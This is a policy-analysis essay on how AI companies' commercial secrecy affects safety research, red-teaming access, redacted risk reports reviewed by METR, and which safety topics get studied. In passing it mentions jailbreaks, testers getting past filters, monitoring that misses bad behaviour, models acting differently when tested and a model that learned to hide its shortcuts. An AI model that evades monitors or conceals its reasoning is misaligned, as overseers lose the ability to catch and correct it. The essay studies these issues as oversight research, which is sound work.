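Anthropic's safety argument deserves to be taken seriously. In the system card, Anthropic expresses concern that Claude could speed up AI development generally and help other companies build dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it is uncertain how severe these risks are. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave a national security reason. For example, the company doesn't want Claude to help adversaries of the United States improve their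 AI chips.

But Anthropic defines the restriction partly in terms of competition. A section of the system card calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards". In the developer guide, the hacking and biology categories concern harm, while the AI development category concerns "competing AI models", which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict.

Jeremy Howard, who leads the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research. On this view, the restriction would widen Anthropic's lead without stopping AI from advancing. The objection is stronger if the danger is the overall pace of AI research, since Anthropic's own work adds to it. If the danger is less careful developers, it makes sense for a company that considers itself careful to exempt itself. But the filter screens requests by subject, not by the sender's safety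 record, so it can block a cautious nonprofit as well as a reckless company.

Anthropic has access routes for qualified outsiders in other dangerous fields. It has a verification programme for defensive cybersecurity work on its Opus models, and in June it was introducing vetted access to Mythos 5 for beneficial biology. Its help page offers no such route for AI development, only a way to report mistaken blocks. An application process for safety researchers would be the obvious addition if the aim were to keep advanced help from careless developers. The evidence establishes that commercial interest helped shape the restriction, but not that Anthropic would have left it out if safety had been its only concern.

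### Why a copyright exemption wouldn't have helped

Some researchers hoped copyright law could protect them. In the US, section 1201 bans bypassing digital locks, and its exemption for security research didn't clearly cover tests for bias or other harmful behaviour. In the 2024 round of exemptions, petitioners asked for one that would let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI to study its trustworthiness.

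The Copyright Office recommended against the proposed exemption from section 1201, and the Librarian of Congress followed that advice in October 2024. The Office found that the researchers' main difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201. Much of what they wanted to do, such as writing unusual prompts in an account they were allowed to use, might not count as bypassing a digital lock. If a company closed a researcher's account, an exemption wouldn't oblige the company to reopen it.

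The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027. A new petition would need evidence that section 1201 itself had stopped research, which may be hard to find when terms of service deter researchers first. Congress could limit what those terms forbid, or developers could change them voluntarily.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue researchers, or close their accounts, for testing the developers' models in good faith and responsibly reporting what they found.

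Longpre and colleagues found that developers often claimed to support independent research but didn't make clear which tests would break their rules. They reported that OpenAI was often lax about enforcement, yet many researchers still hesitated to test its models. So a rarely enforced rule can still deter people, especially those without a famous employer or a lawyer.

Their paper also mentions Reid Southen, an artist whose tests showed that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Southen got it to produce close copies of film stills, and Midjourney banned him. The ban protected the company from evidence that might help copyright owners sue it. The company's commercial interest was in hiding its possible use of other people's property rather than guarding its own.

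Companies have good reason to worry that promising not to close researchers' accounts would attract impostors, since Anthropic's academic and security research programmes attracted them. Longpre and colleagues suggested that a university or another independent body could vet researchers before they began. Developers could also decide appeals under published rules. Either measure would burden developers, but much less than giving unlimited access to everyone who claims to be a researcher.

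Most developers' existing safe harbours are narrower, covering security research, such as finding a way into another customer's account, but not other good-faith work, such as testing whether a model deceives its users. OpenAI extended its protection to some academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal, although the researchers who wrote the draft thought the scope of that protection remained unclear. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given selected researchers free use of their models, but these researchers can still lose their accounts for breaking the terms.

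*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, calls for a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a central body to pass each report to every developer it might affect. The central body matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. A researcher who reports it only to the first company leaves the rest exposed, but testing all of their models could mean breaking several companies' terms.

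A safe harbour would protect researchers while they studied what customers can already see. Even a generous one wouldn't give them weights, raw reasoning traces or details of training, so developers could offer it without giving away trade secrets. Developers could still forbid researchers from selling a student model they had trained for an experiment.

### Turning to open-weight models

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by downloading an open-weight model. Its developer can't close an account, switch the model halfway through a test or withdraw a version that other people need to check the results. The researcher can also retrain the model and record its internal activity.

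The advantages of open-weight models make it hard to tell how many researchers have avoided closed models because of developers' rules. Nearly all the research on tamper-resistant weights used open-weight models because it required access to the weights, and a safe harbour wouldn't have changed that. Cost also matters, since a university can run a small open-weight model on its own computers.

A count of the models used in safety papers would not separate these reasons. A better test would look only at studies that need just a model's answers, such as tests of jailbreaks or bias. If those studies also moved towards open-weight models after a company tightened its terms, while prices and abilities stayed about the same, the terms would be a likely cause. Interviews could help find projects that researchers dropped before writing anything.

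Some findings from open-weight models carry over to closed models better than others. Work on open-weight models can show that a problem is possible. For example, when researchers found that training on harmless tasks could weaken refusals in several families of models, they gave every developer a reason to check for the same effect. Open-weight models are also useful for testing methods. If a way of detecting hidden goals fails on a small model whose goals the researchers planted themselves, nobody should rely on it for a larger one.

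The size of an effect is much less likely to carry over. Javaheri and colleagues' results on distillation defences, for example, came from small student models trained only on maths. The strongest open-weight models are closer to the leading closed ones in ability, but few universities can afford to run them, let alone retrain them. Two models with equal scores on ability tests may also have had very different safety training.

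Reassuring results are the hardest to transfer from one model to another. Suppose an open-weight model shows no deception in 1,000 independent tests. If its true rate of deception on such tests were 0.3%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.997^1,000, or about 5%. The researchers could therefore be fairly confident that the rate was below 0.3% for that model in those tests, but the result would put no limit on the rate for Claude or GPT.

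Closed models also come with filters, account checks and monitoring that a downloaded model lacks. Researchers need access to Claude itself, rather than an open-weight model, to find out whether Anthropic's biology filter misses a certain kind of request or whether Claude behaves differently when it detects signs that it is being tested.

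## Trade secrets in risk reports and outside evaluation

A few outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute, examine closed models with the developer's help. They can see internal evidence that customers can't, but in return the developer usually gets some control over what they publish.

### What an evaluator needs

Some developers publish risk reports arguing that a particular danger from their models is low. Readers can judge whether the argument makes sense, but to check whether it's true they need the underlying data, some of which would also be useful to a competitor or an attacker.

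| Claim | What an evaluator needs to check it | What the developer fears |
|---|---|---|
| AI isn't yet speeding up the company's research dangerously | Test scores and dates for unreleased models, growth in computing power | Competitors learn how far ahead it is and which methods work |
| The model has no harmful aims of its own | Reasoning traces, details of training, examples of bad behaviour | Competitors learn how it trains models |
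| Monitoring would catch sabotage | The monitor's design and the cases it missed | Attackers, or a model, learn how to avoid it |
| Filters stop dangerous requests | The filter's design and the attempts that got through | Attackers learn how to get past it |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) gives two reasons for keeping safety information private. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". The company's solution is to show the information to evaluators, who publish evidence and conclusions about the risks. It announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. It also wants evaluators to be independent, meaning they hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially.

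### What METR may publish

METR has worked for Anthropic under several arrangements. For a September test of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire. It also had ten working days to test the model with its reasoning visible. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the final text.

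*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) was based only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. For METR's longer study of research speed, published in November, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

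Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the six METR evaluators with employee-like access can publish their conclusions without a company veto. This makes them more independent, but evaluators with that freedom can still have to leave out the evidence for their conclusions.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. An evaluator that wants to be invited back might also hesitate to dispute redactions, though there is no public evidence that METR has held back.

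METR has some protection against financial pressure. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, and METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. It has also criticized Anthropic in public, concluding in May that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on evidence that appeared after the model's release.

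### The study of research speed

If AI speeds up AI research, each model can help build the next one sooner, which leaves less time to find and fix problems. METR set out to measure how much this was happening at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

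Part of the evidence came from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
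| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been a surprise |

The scores alone are compatible with either almost no acceleration or nearly three years' progress in one year. METR's other evidence therefore matters a great deal, but readers can't see most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret.

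METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. By that estimate, if the overall rate doubled, other factors alone would have raised it to only about 1.2 times its earlier level. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on AI's share, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another scientist who saw it might reach a different figure. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) quotes METR's view that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

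Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation from the study puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. Whether that extrapolation is reasonable depends partly on what might slow progress, and outsiders can't examine all the evidence on that.

#### The public and private versions

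In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research less than twice as fast. Brinsa reports that the company was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was a speed-up of just under 2 times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

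The exact number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

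A competitor would gain very little from learning that a figure of just under two might really be over two. Anthropic's need to protect its methods therefore doesn't explain well why it left this uncertainty out of the public version.

### Withheld examples in the October review

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed a different claim, that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave much less credit to safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

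They read some examples in the internal report that were missing from the public version, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have had too favourable a view of the monitoring, even if everything in the report was accurate.

Examples of monitoring failures wouldn't usually help a competitor build a stronger model. They could help an attacker, or teach a future model to avoid detection if they ended up in its training data, so a company would have good reason to remove technical details. But it could usually still publish how many failures it found and how serious they were. If it withholds that too, the likelier explanations are embarrassment or a wish to reassure customers.

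### Two reasons for the same redaction

Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The company's head of UK and Ireland also called the material "highly commercially sensitive" in a letter to a UK House of Commons committee (White, 2026). Both descriptions can be true of the same information. A method that speeds up research is valuable because competitors don't have it, and AI would advance faster if they did.

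The safety argument for secrecy is strong if the pace of progress is itself dangerous. If Anthropic has found a way to double its research speed, publishing the method might let every competent laboratory do the same, including careless ones, and nobody could withdraw the method afterwards. Amodei has called for the industry to slow down, and giving competitors faster methods would work against that.

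But Anthropic can still use a method it keeps secret to advance faster than others, so secrecy preserves its lead and slows the field less than giving up the method would. Anthropic could reply that a lead gives a careful developer time to pause, and its delay in training its next model is some evidence that it will use that time. A competitor with no interest in safety would hide the same method, though, so the redaction alone can't show whether safety or commercial advantage mattered more.

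Secrecy also hinders safety work. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that developers need enough detail about one another's safety practices to try them on their own models. They rarely share this privately because competition and the law make it difficult, so they learn mostly from what others publish. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that published evidence lets outside scientists take part in setting standards and makes it easier to spot an incompetent or overly friendly evaluator. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. For example, METR published an appendix on methods with its investigation of OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, but not the prompts or code.

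Cotra's first point is the hardest to reconcile with trade secrecy. A report that describes a safety method in enough detail for a competitor to copy may also reveal how the company trains its models. The competitor could then use the report to make its own models safer and to improve them in other ways.

### Separating the reasons

The commercial and safety reasons don't always favour the same redactions, so comparing how a company treats different kinds of information can show which reason it is acting on.

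| Information | Would publishing it cost the company its lead? | Would it speed up AI in general? |
|---|---|---|
| A new training method that works well | Yes | Yes |
| The price paid to a data supplier | Somewhat | Hardly |
| An older method that all its main competitors already use | Hardly | Yes, among smaller developers |
| The number of times monitoring missed bad behaviour | Hardly | Hardly |

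A company worried only about the pace of AI would publish the supplier's price and hide the older method, while one worried only about its competitors would do the opposite. If a company hides a method in a risk report but publishes similar methods elsewhere to attract customers or staff, concern about the pace of AI probably isn't its main reason for hiding the method.

#### An outsider checks each cut

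An evaluator who can read the full text can make these comparisons without publishing secrets. There is some precedent. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the redactions after METR had seen drafts with and without them. In March, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report with access to five passages missing from the public version.

METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 with several redactions. METR's Lucas Sato listed what was removed, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning traces and details of a checklist of assurances, and confirmed that none of the redactions had changed METR's conclusions. This explanation took only a few lines and is much more useful to readers than unexplained redactions.

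The evaluator could also record whether each redacted passage would help competitors, help attackers, or mainly embarrass the company. But a developer can avoid this check by leaving evidence out of the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on private evidence but contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. METR didn't assess whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. A proper review would have to start from the evidence the company used rather than the report.

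#### Redactions that expire

A trade secret can last as long as its owner keeps it secret, but its effect on the pace of AI fades as others make the same discovery. If a competitor has a 10% chance each month of finding a hidden method for itself, the chance that it has found the method is about 72% after a year (1 − 0.9^12) and about 92% after two years. Publishing the method then would speed up the competitor much less than publishing it at the start.

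A redaction could expire after a year unless the company gave an evaluator a specific reason to extend it. Scientists could then check whether METR had interpreted the evidence correctly. But AI may change a great deal in a year, so the evidence could come out too late to affect the decision it was about. Expiring redactions would work best alongside some form of confidential access in the meantime.

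#### Confidential disclosure to officials

A dispute in the UK is now testing that option. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that on 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for either the full text of METR's November report or an explanation of each redaction. White refused on 4 December and gave one general reason for all the redactions. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing.

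The same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety. His request removes most of the stated objection, because sharing the document privately with MPs wouldn't accelerate anyone's research.

The remaining objection, that the report could leak, is fair. Even METR had two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, and a parliamentary committee isn't set up to guard AI secrets. Anthropic could address this risk by letting members read the report in a secure room or by asking the AI Security Institute to check the redactions for them. Refusing those arrangements on safety grounds would be much harder to justify.

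### What governments can see

Government institutes have sometimes had deeper access than a parliamentary committee could expect. In 2025 Anthropic gave the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, early versions of its filters, as well as models with some safeguards removed. The testers found ways past the filters, including one that led Anthropic to redesign part of the system. OpenAI gave the UK institute similar access to its safeguards against biological misuse.

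Most of these highly sensitive secrets would help an attacker rather than a competitor. That fits the idea that companies share information more readily when their commercial position isn't at stake. It also fits the simpler explanation that governments know a lot about weapons and hacking and have secure places to work.

This access is voluntary, so a developer that generally allows testing can still withhold a particular model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to the UK institute for testing. On 3 December, a Foreign Office minister told MPs that the institute had a strong relationship with Anthropic and still tested the world's most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026).

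#### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

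The law thus treats trade secrets and public safety as separate grounds for redaction, but a company can claim both, and no outsider has to approve the redaction. The rule applies only to documents that developers publish to comply with the law, not to a study by METR. Large developers must separately send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

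The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to an arrangement in which only a regulator sees everything. Developers that sign its safety chapter give the European Commission's AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports without commercial redactions. When the public needs a version, they can publish a summary that leaves out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. The EU's AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets they receive. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but it must still meet the Act's own obligations.

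Neither system would necessarily have given officials the evidence METR saw. A European model report is due by the time a model goes on the market, while some of METR's most useful data concerned models that Anthropic hadn't released. California's rules cover internal use, but the state receives only a summary.

#### What companies publish voluntarily

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the Stanford-led project to which Anthropic gave its answers about training data, scores developers on 100 disclosure items. The average score fell from 58 the year before to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, although the researchers had also changed many of the questions. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and xAI 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release. They regard data and computing as close to the core of their trade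 secrets, but not the effects of a model on its users, so commercial secrecy explains only part of the pattern.

IBM scored 95 and was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce it. It also let auditors examine the data. IBM had less to lose from disclosure because its models were smaller and it published their weights. It also sells mainly to businesses, which may want to know what went into a model before they rely on it, so openness about training data could help it win customers.

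## What laboratories and funders choose to study

If developers' interest in protecting their intellectual property steers safety research as a whole, it should affect how many papers appear on each topic. Several groups have counted the papers, and their counts are consistent with commercial influence on some topics, but they are much weaker evidence about the influence of intellectual property in particular.

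### Counting papers

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. All were about developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. The researchers put each paper in the category that fitted best and used a language model to check their choices.

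| Topic | Papers out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Human feedback: training models on people's judgements of their answers | 31 |
| Interpretability: working out what a model's internal numbers represent | 19 |
| Robustness: coping with unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design: building AI in ways that are safer from the start | 2 |
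| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Model organisms: models deliberately given a fault so that people can study it | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety: risks from AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Control: limiting the harm a model could do if it had aims of its own | 0 |

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five companies with six American universities. From 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, they used a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. They also searched all the papers for keywords about risks that arise once people are using a model. About 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with these risks. Some of the results, adjusted for each institution's share of the authors, were as follows:

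| Subject | University papers (of 3,578) | Company papers (of 1,527) |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Medical uses | 53 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Relative to their total output, companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did, but addressed misinformation only about a third as often. Customers pay for accurate answers, while much of the harm from misinformation falls on other people. Keyword searches are crude, though, and the numbers are small enough that a few missed papers could change the ratios.

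*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a newer and much larger count, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of each year's papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 35% were about interpretability, 19% about red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 18% about alignment training. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were about control, deception, tests for dangerous abilities or biological risks.

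These proportions depend heavily on definitions. Silva counted about half as many safety papers as papers on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorted papers by keyword and found almost equal numbers on safety and ethics (2,874 and 2,959), plus 609 that mixed the two. Silva's study is very critical of what the field leaves out, but it adapted its list of safety topics partly from a research agenda by Anthropic staff, so an AI developer helped shape its categories.

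Conference papers are also only part of the published research. Silva found only 11 papers on dangerous abilities in six years of conferences, while *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 13 papers on testing whether AI can act autonomously and six on testing for knowledge of biological and chemical weapons. Developers publish many such tests in the safety documents that accompany their models, which conferences do not review.

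None of these counts includes a figure for research on preventing copying. Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out work on making models harder to steal, and Silva's 19 safety topics don't include it. The Lock-LLM workshop alone listed about 40 papers, more than the 28 Silva found on several catastrophic risks, but workshops accept papers more readily than main conferences.

### Commercial value and other explanations

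Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives for a company to study a safety topic: a better reputation, compliance with regulation and a more useful product. Human feedback offers all three. Researchers developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots far more helpful. It was the largest topic in the companies' research.

If usefulness drives company research, companies should study human feedback more than other researchers do, and the counts fit that prediction. Human feedback made up 39% of the company papers, while the nearest equivalents in Silva's count, alignment training and ways to supervise very capable models, made up 23%. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different years and define their topics differently, and some of the conference papers also came from companies.

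Commercial motives don't explain interpretability research as easily. It may eventually help companies build better models, but few customers notice it. Anthropic wrote most of the company papers on it, which Delaney and colleagues suggest may reflect that company's values and history more than a general business incentive. Interpretability is also practical for universities because they can study it on small models.

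Other gaps have several plausible causes. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the main AI conferences for work on cognitive and mental health. Among about 18,000 papers from 2025 they found ten, including none on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising. Only two papers dealt with addiction to AI. They offer five explanations:

- Companies give priority to harms that the law already covers.
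- They prefer problems whose solution makes a product more attractive.
- Some harms, such as a violent image, are easier to recognize than others.
- Researchers favour problems that promise quick results.
- Academics tend to follow the industry's lead.

Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that this list rests heavily on their own perception. The commercial explanation is plausible for addiction, since a company that profits from frequent use has little reason to discourage it. But addiction would be hard to study even without commercial pressure, because finding out whether a chatbot makes people dependent could mean following them for months, whereas a researcher can check an answer for hate speech in seconds.

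Secrecy adds to the difficulty, because a chatbot's developer owns the records of what people ask it and how often they return. Strauss and colleagues call withholding such data an economically rational response to competition and the risk of lawsuits. Competitors could learn from the logs which features keep customers coming back, and lawyers could use any evidence of harm they contain. Protecting users' privacy is another reason to withhold the data.

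Lack of access can't explain everything. Silva found that only 0.4% of safety papers used evidence from an audit, compared with 4.9% of ethics papers, even though ethics researchers also deal with companies that guard their systems. Part of the difference probably comes from the methods each group learns and the work its conferences reward.

The balance between attack and defence research also fits poorly with the idea that asset protection dominates the field. A company that wants to guard its models needs defences, but *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that researchers may have too little incentive to work on defences rather than attacks. Its evidence comes from papers cited in 37 surveys and overviews, so it may partly reflect what survey writers find interesting. Companies may also keep their best defences private to avoid helping attackers,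 as Delaney and colleagues expected of robustness research.

Property interests affect Delaney and colleagues' findings in two other ways. Companies may not publish a safety method that also makes models more capable, because competitors could use it. Studying how different companies' AI systems interact might also require developers to work together, which they may avoid for fear of revealing trade secrets. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on such interactions, although their search missed some relevant work by DeepMind.

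### A model of market incentives

Economic theory can show what companies would do if profit were their only motive. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer and several competing firms that build products on its model. The example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

They make their decisions in this order:

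1. The developer decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each agency negotiates a fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own chatbot.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell.

Each company tries to maximize its profit, taking into account how the others will respond later. Accidents cost the agencies money. The developer doesn't pay for them directly, but it still benefits from safety because agencies will pay more for a safer model.

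An agency's cost for each sale is

*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β.

Here *n* is the amount of safety data the developer uses and *k* is the amount the agency adds. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the developer's general data are less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own. The number *b* sets how expensive accidents are, β sets how quickly training reduces them, and *a* is the cost that would remain even with a perfectly trained model.

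#### Why the agencies may invest more than suits the industry

Suppose an agency can spend $1 million on safety training that saves it $800,000 in accident costs. The savings also let it expand and take $400,000 of profit from its competitors. The agency gains $200,000 overall, but because the $400,000 came from its competitors, the agencies as a group lose $200,000.

In Tsoy's model, competition multiplies the benefit an agency sees in lower costs, compared with the benefit to the whole industry, by

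(2 + γ(*m* − 2)) / (2 − γ),

where *m* is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, is how similar their products are. With five agencies and γ = 0.5, the result is about 2.3. If β is 1, each agency then aims for about 1.5 times the safety that would maximize the industry's profit.

That isn't necessarily too much for the public, because lower costs also benefit the agencies' customers. When the model includes that benefit, the agencies in this example aim for about 3% too little.

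#### Why the developer may invest too little

Suppose the developer could spend $1 million on training that would save each of five agencies $300,000. The total saving of $1.5 million would justify the expense. But if negotiations give the developer only half the saving, it gets back $750,000 and won't pay for the training. The agencies would gain by covering the $250,000 shortfall together, but each negotiates separately.

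With a flat subscription fee, when the agencies also do some training, the developer uses only φ^(1/(1 − ρ)) of the safety data that would be best for the industry, where φ is the developer's bargaining power, meaning its share of the gains from a deal. If φ and ρ are both 0.5, the developer uses a quarter of the ideal amount. The agencies then do more training themselves, so their chatbots end up just as safe but at a higher total cost. If the agencies do no training, their chatbots' safety depends on the developer alone.

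#### What the model omits about copying

Tsoy's main model has only one developer and leaves out distillation, stolen weights, trade secrets and catastrophic risks, so its results can't show whether protecting an AI model from copying draws money away from other safety work.

They do suggest an argument for protection, because the developer invests more when it has more bargaining power. If the agencies could switch to a cheap copy, the developer would accept lower fees and earn less from making its model safer. In the example above, halving φ to 0.25 would cut the developer's safety data by another three-quarters. Stopping copying could therefore increase its spending on safety.

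Adding a competitor could also have the opposite effect, if developers began to compete on safety as the agencies do. Staff who block distillers have less time to prevent accidents. Even a well-protected developer in this model has a reason to prevent only the harms that cost its customers money. If an addictive chatbot brought the agencies more business, nobody in the model would gain by making it less addictive.

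### What different sponsors want

Developers' stated priorities differ from the topics of conference papers. According to Silva, most of their safety frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. NVIDIA's framework also includes unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's includes harm from ordinary use. The small number of conference papers on weapons doesn't prove that developers neglect the subject, since publishing the details could be dangerous.

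Governments can pay for research that offers companies little immediate benefit. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that seeks mathematical guarantees that an AI system is safe. The companies that Delaney and colleagues studied had published only two papers in the wider category of safety by design. They had a commercial reason to avoid this approach, because it could take years and might require abandoning the methods behind their products. Its technical ambition might also deter researchers who have no product to sell.

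The 2026 workshop on technical AI governance at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, covered both research that AI developers could use in their own businesses and research less obviously useful to them. *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research* (Soder and Wei) gives evaluations, safeguards and access controls as examples of the workshop's subject, all of which are of the first kind. The second kind includes six papers presented by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that proposes an international agreement to restrict the training of AI models.

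MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes research on how governments could enforce such limits. One paper found that a developer could get around monitoring by splitting its training among many small groups of computers. The developer could exceed 10^26 calculations, the highest threshold in current regulations, with less than $4 billion of hardware. Another paper examines how countries could check that nobody is doing forbidden AI research, for example by reviewing code and protecting whistleblowers. A third describes using a chip's power consumption and memory use to detect whether it is training a model.

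| Who sets the priority | What they want studied | Commercial use for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, in most safety frameworks | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Helps to justify a release and protects its reputation |
| UK research agency | Mathematical guarantees of safety | Little in the near future |
| ICML workshop | Evaluations, safeguards, access controls | Considerable |
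| MIRI | Checking limits on AI training and research | Little, unless the limits also bind competitors |

Of these agendas, only the one from MIRI, which has no model to sell, includes ways to check that companies obey a limit on training. Similarly, Strauss and colleagues report that among the institutions they studied, only the universities still paid attention to ethics and bias in generative AI. University researchers may also receive company money, so their affiliation doesn't rule out funding from a developer.

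Even MIRI's research allows for secrecy. One of its papers proposes a device that records everything entering or leaving a data centre but sends auditors only hashes, short codes calculated from the data. If the owner later resent the same inputs, the auditors could check that the codes matched without reading the data. This would protect trade secrets, but rival governments would also want it to protect military information.

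Developers also have some say in the wider field's priorities. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an international report on AI safety, lists Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum on its 14-member steering committee. Most of the other members come from universities and research institutes, and all contributors take part as individuals, so his seat shows that the industry is involved but not that it decides the outcome.

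### Safety work that doesn't protect the developer

Developers publish much research that does not prevent copying, and some of it makes them look bad. Anthropic's researchers pioneered work on model organisms, even though, as Delaney and colleagues point out, deliberately building deceptive models can alarm the public and encourage regulation. Such work can also be used in court as evidence that the company knew its products might be unsafe. Google reported that a training penalty had accidentally taught a model to hide its shortcuts, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

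The companies in Strauss and colleagues' study also devoted a larger share of their generative AI papers to safety and reliability (16%) than the universities did (12%). And developers published their early work on human feedback, one of the most commercially valuable safety techniques, which allowed competitors to use it.

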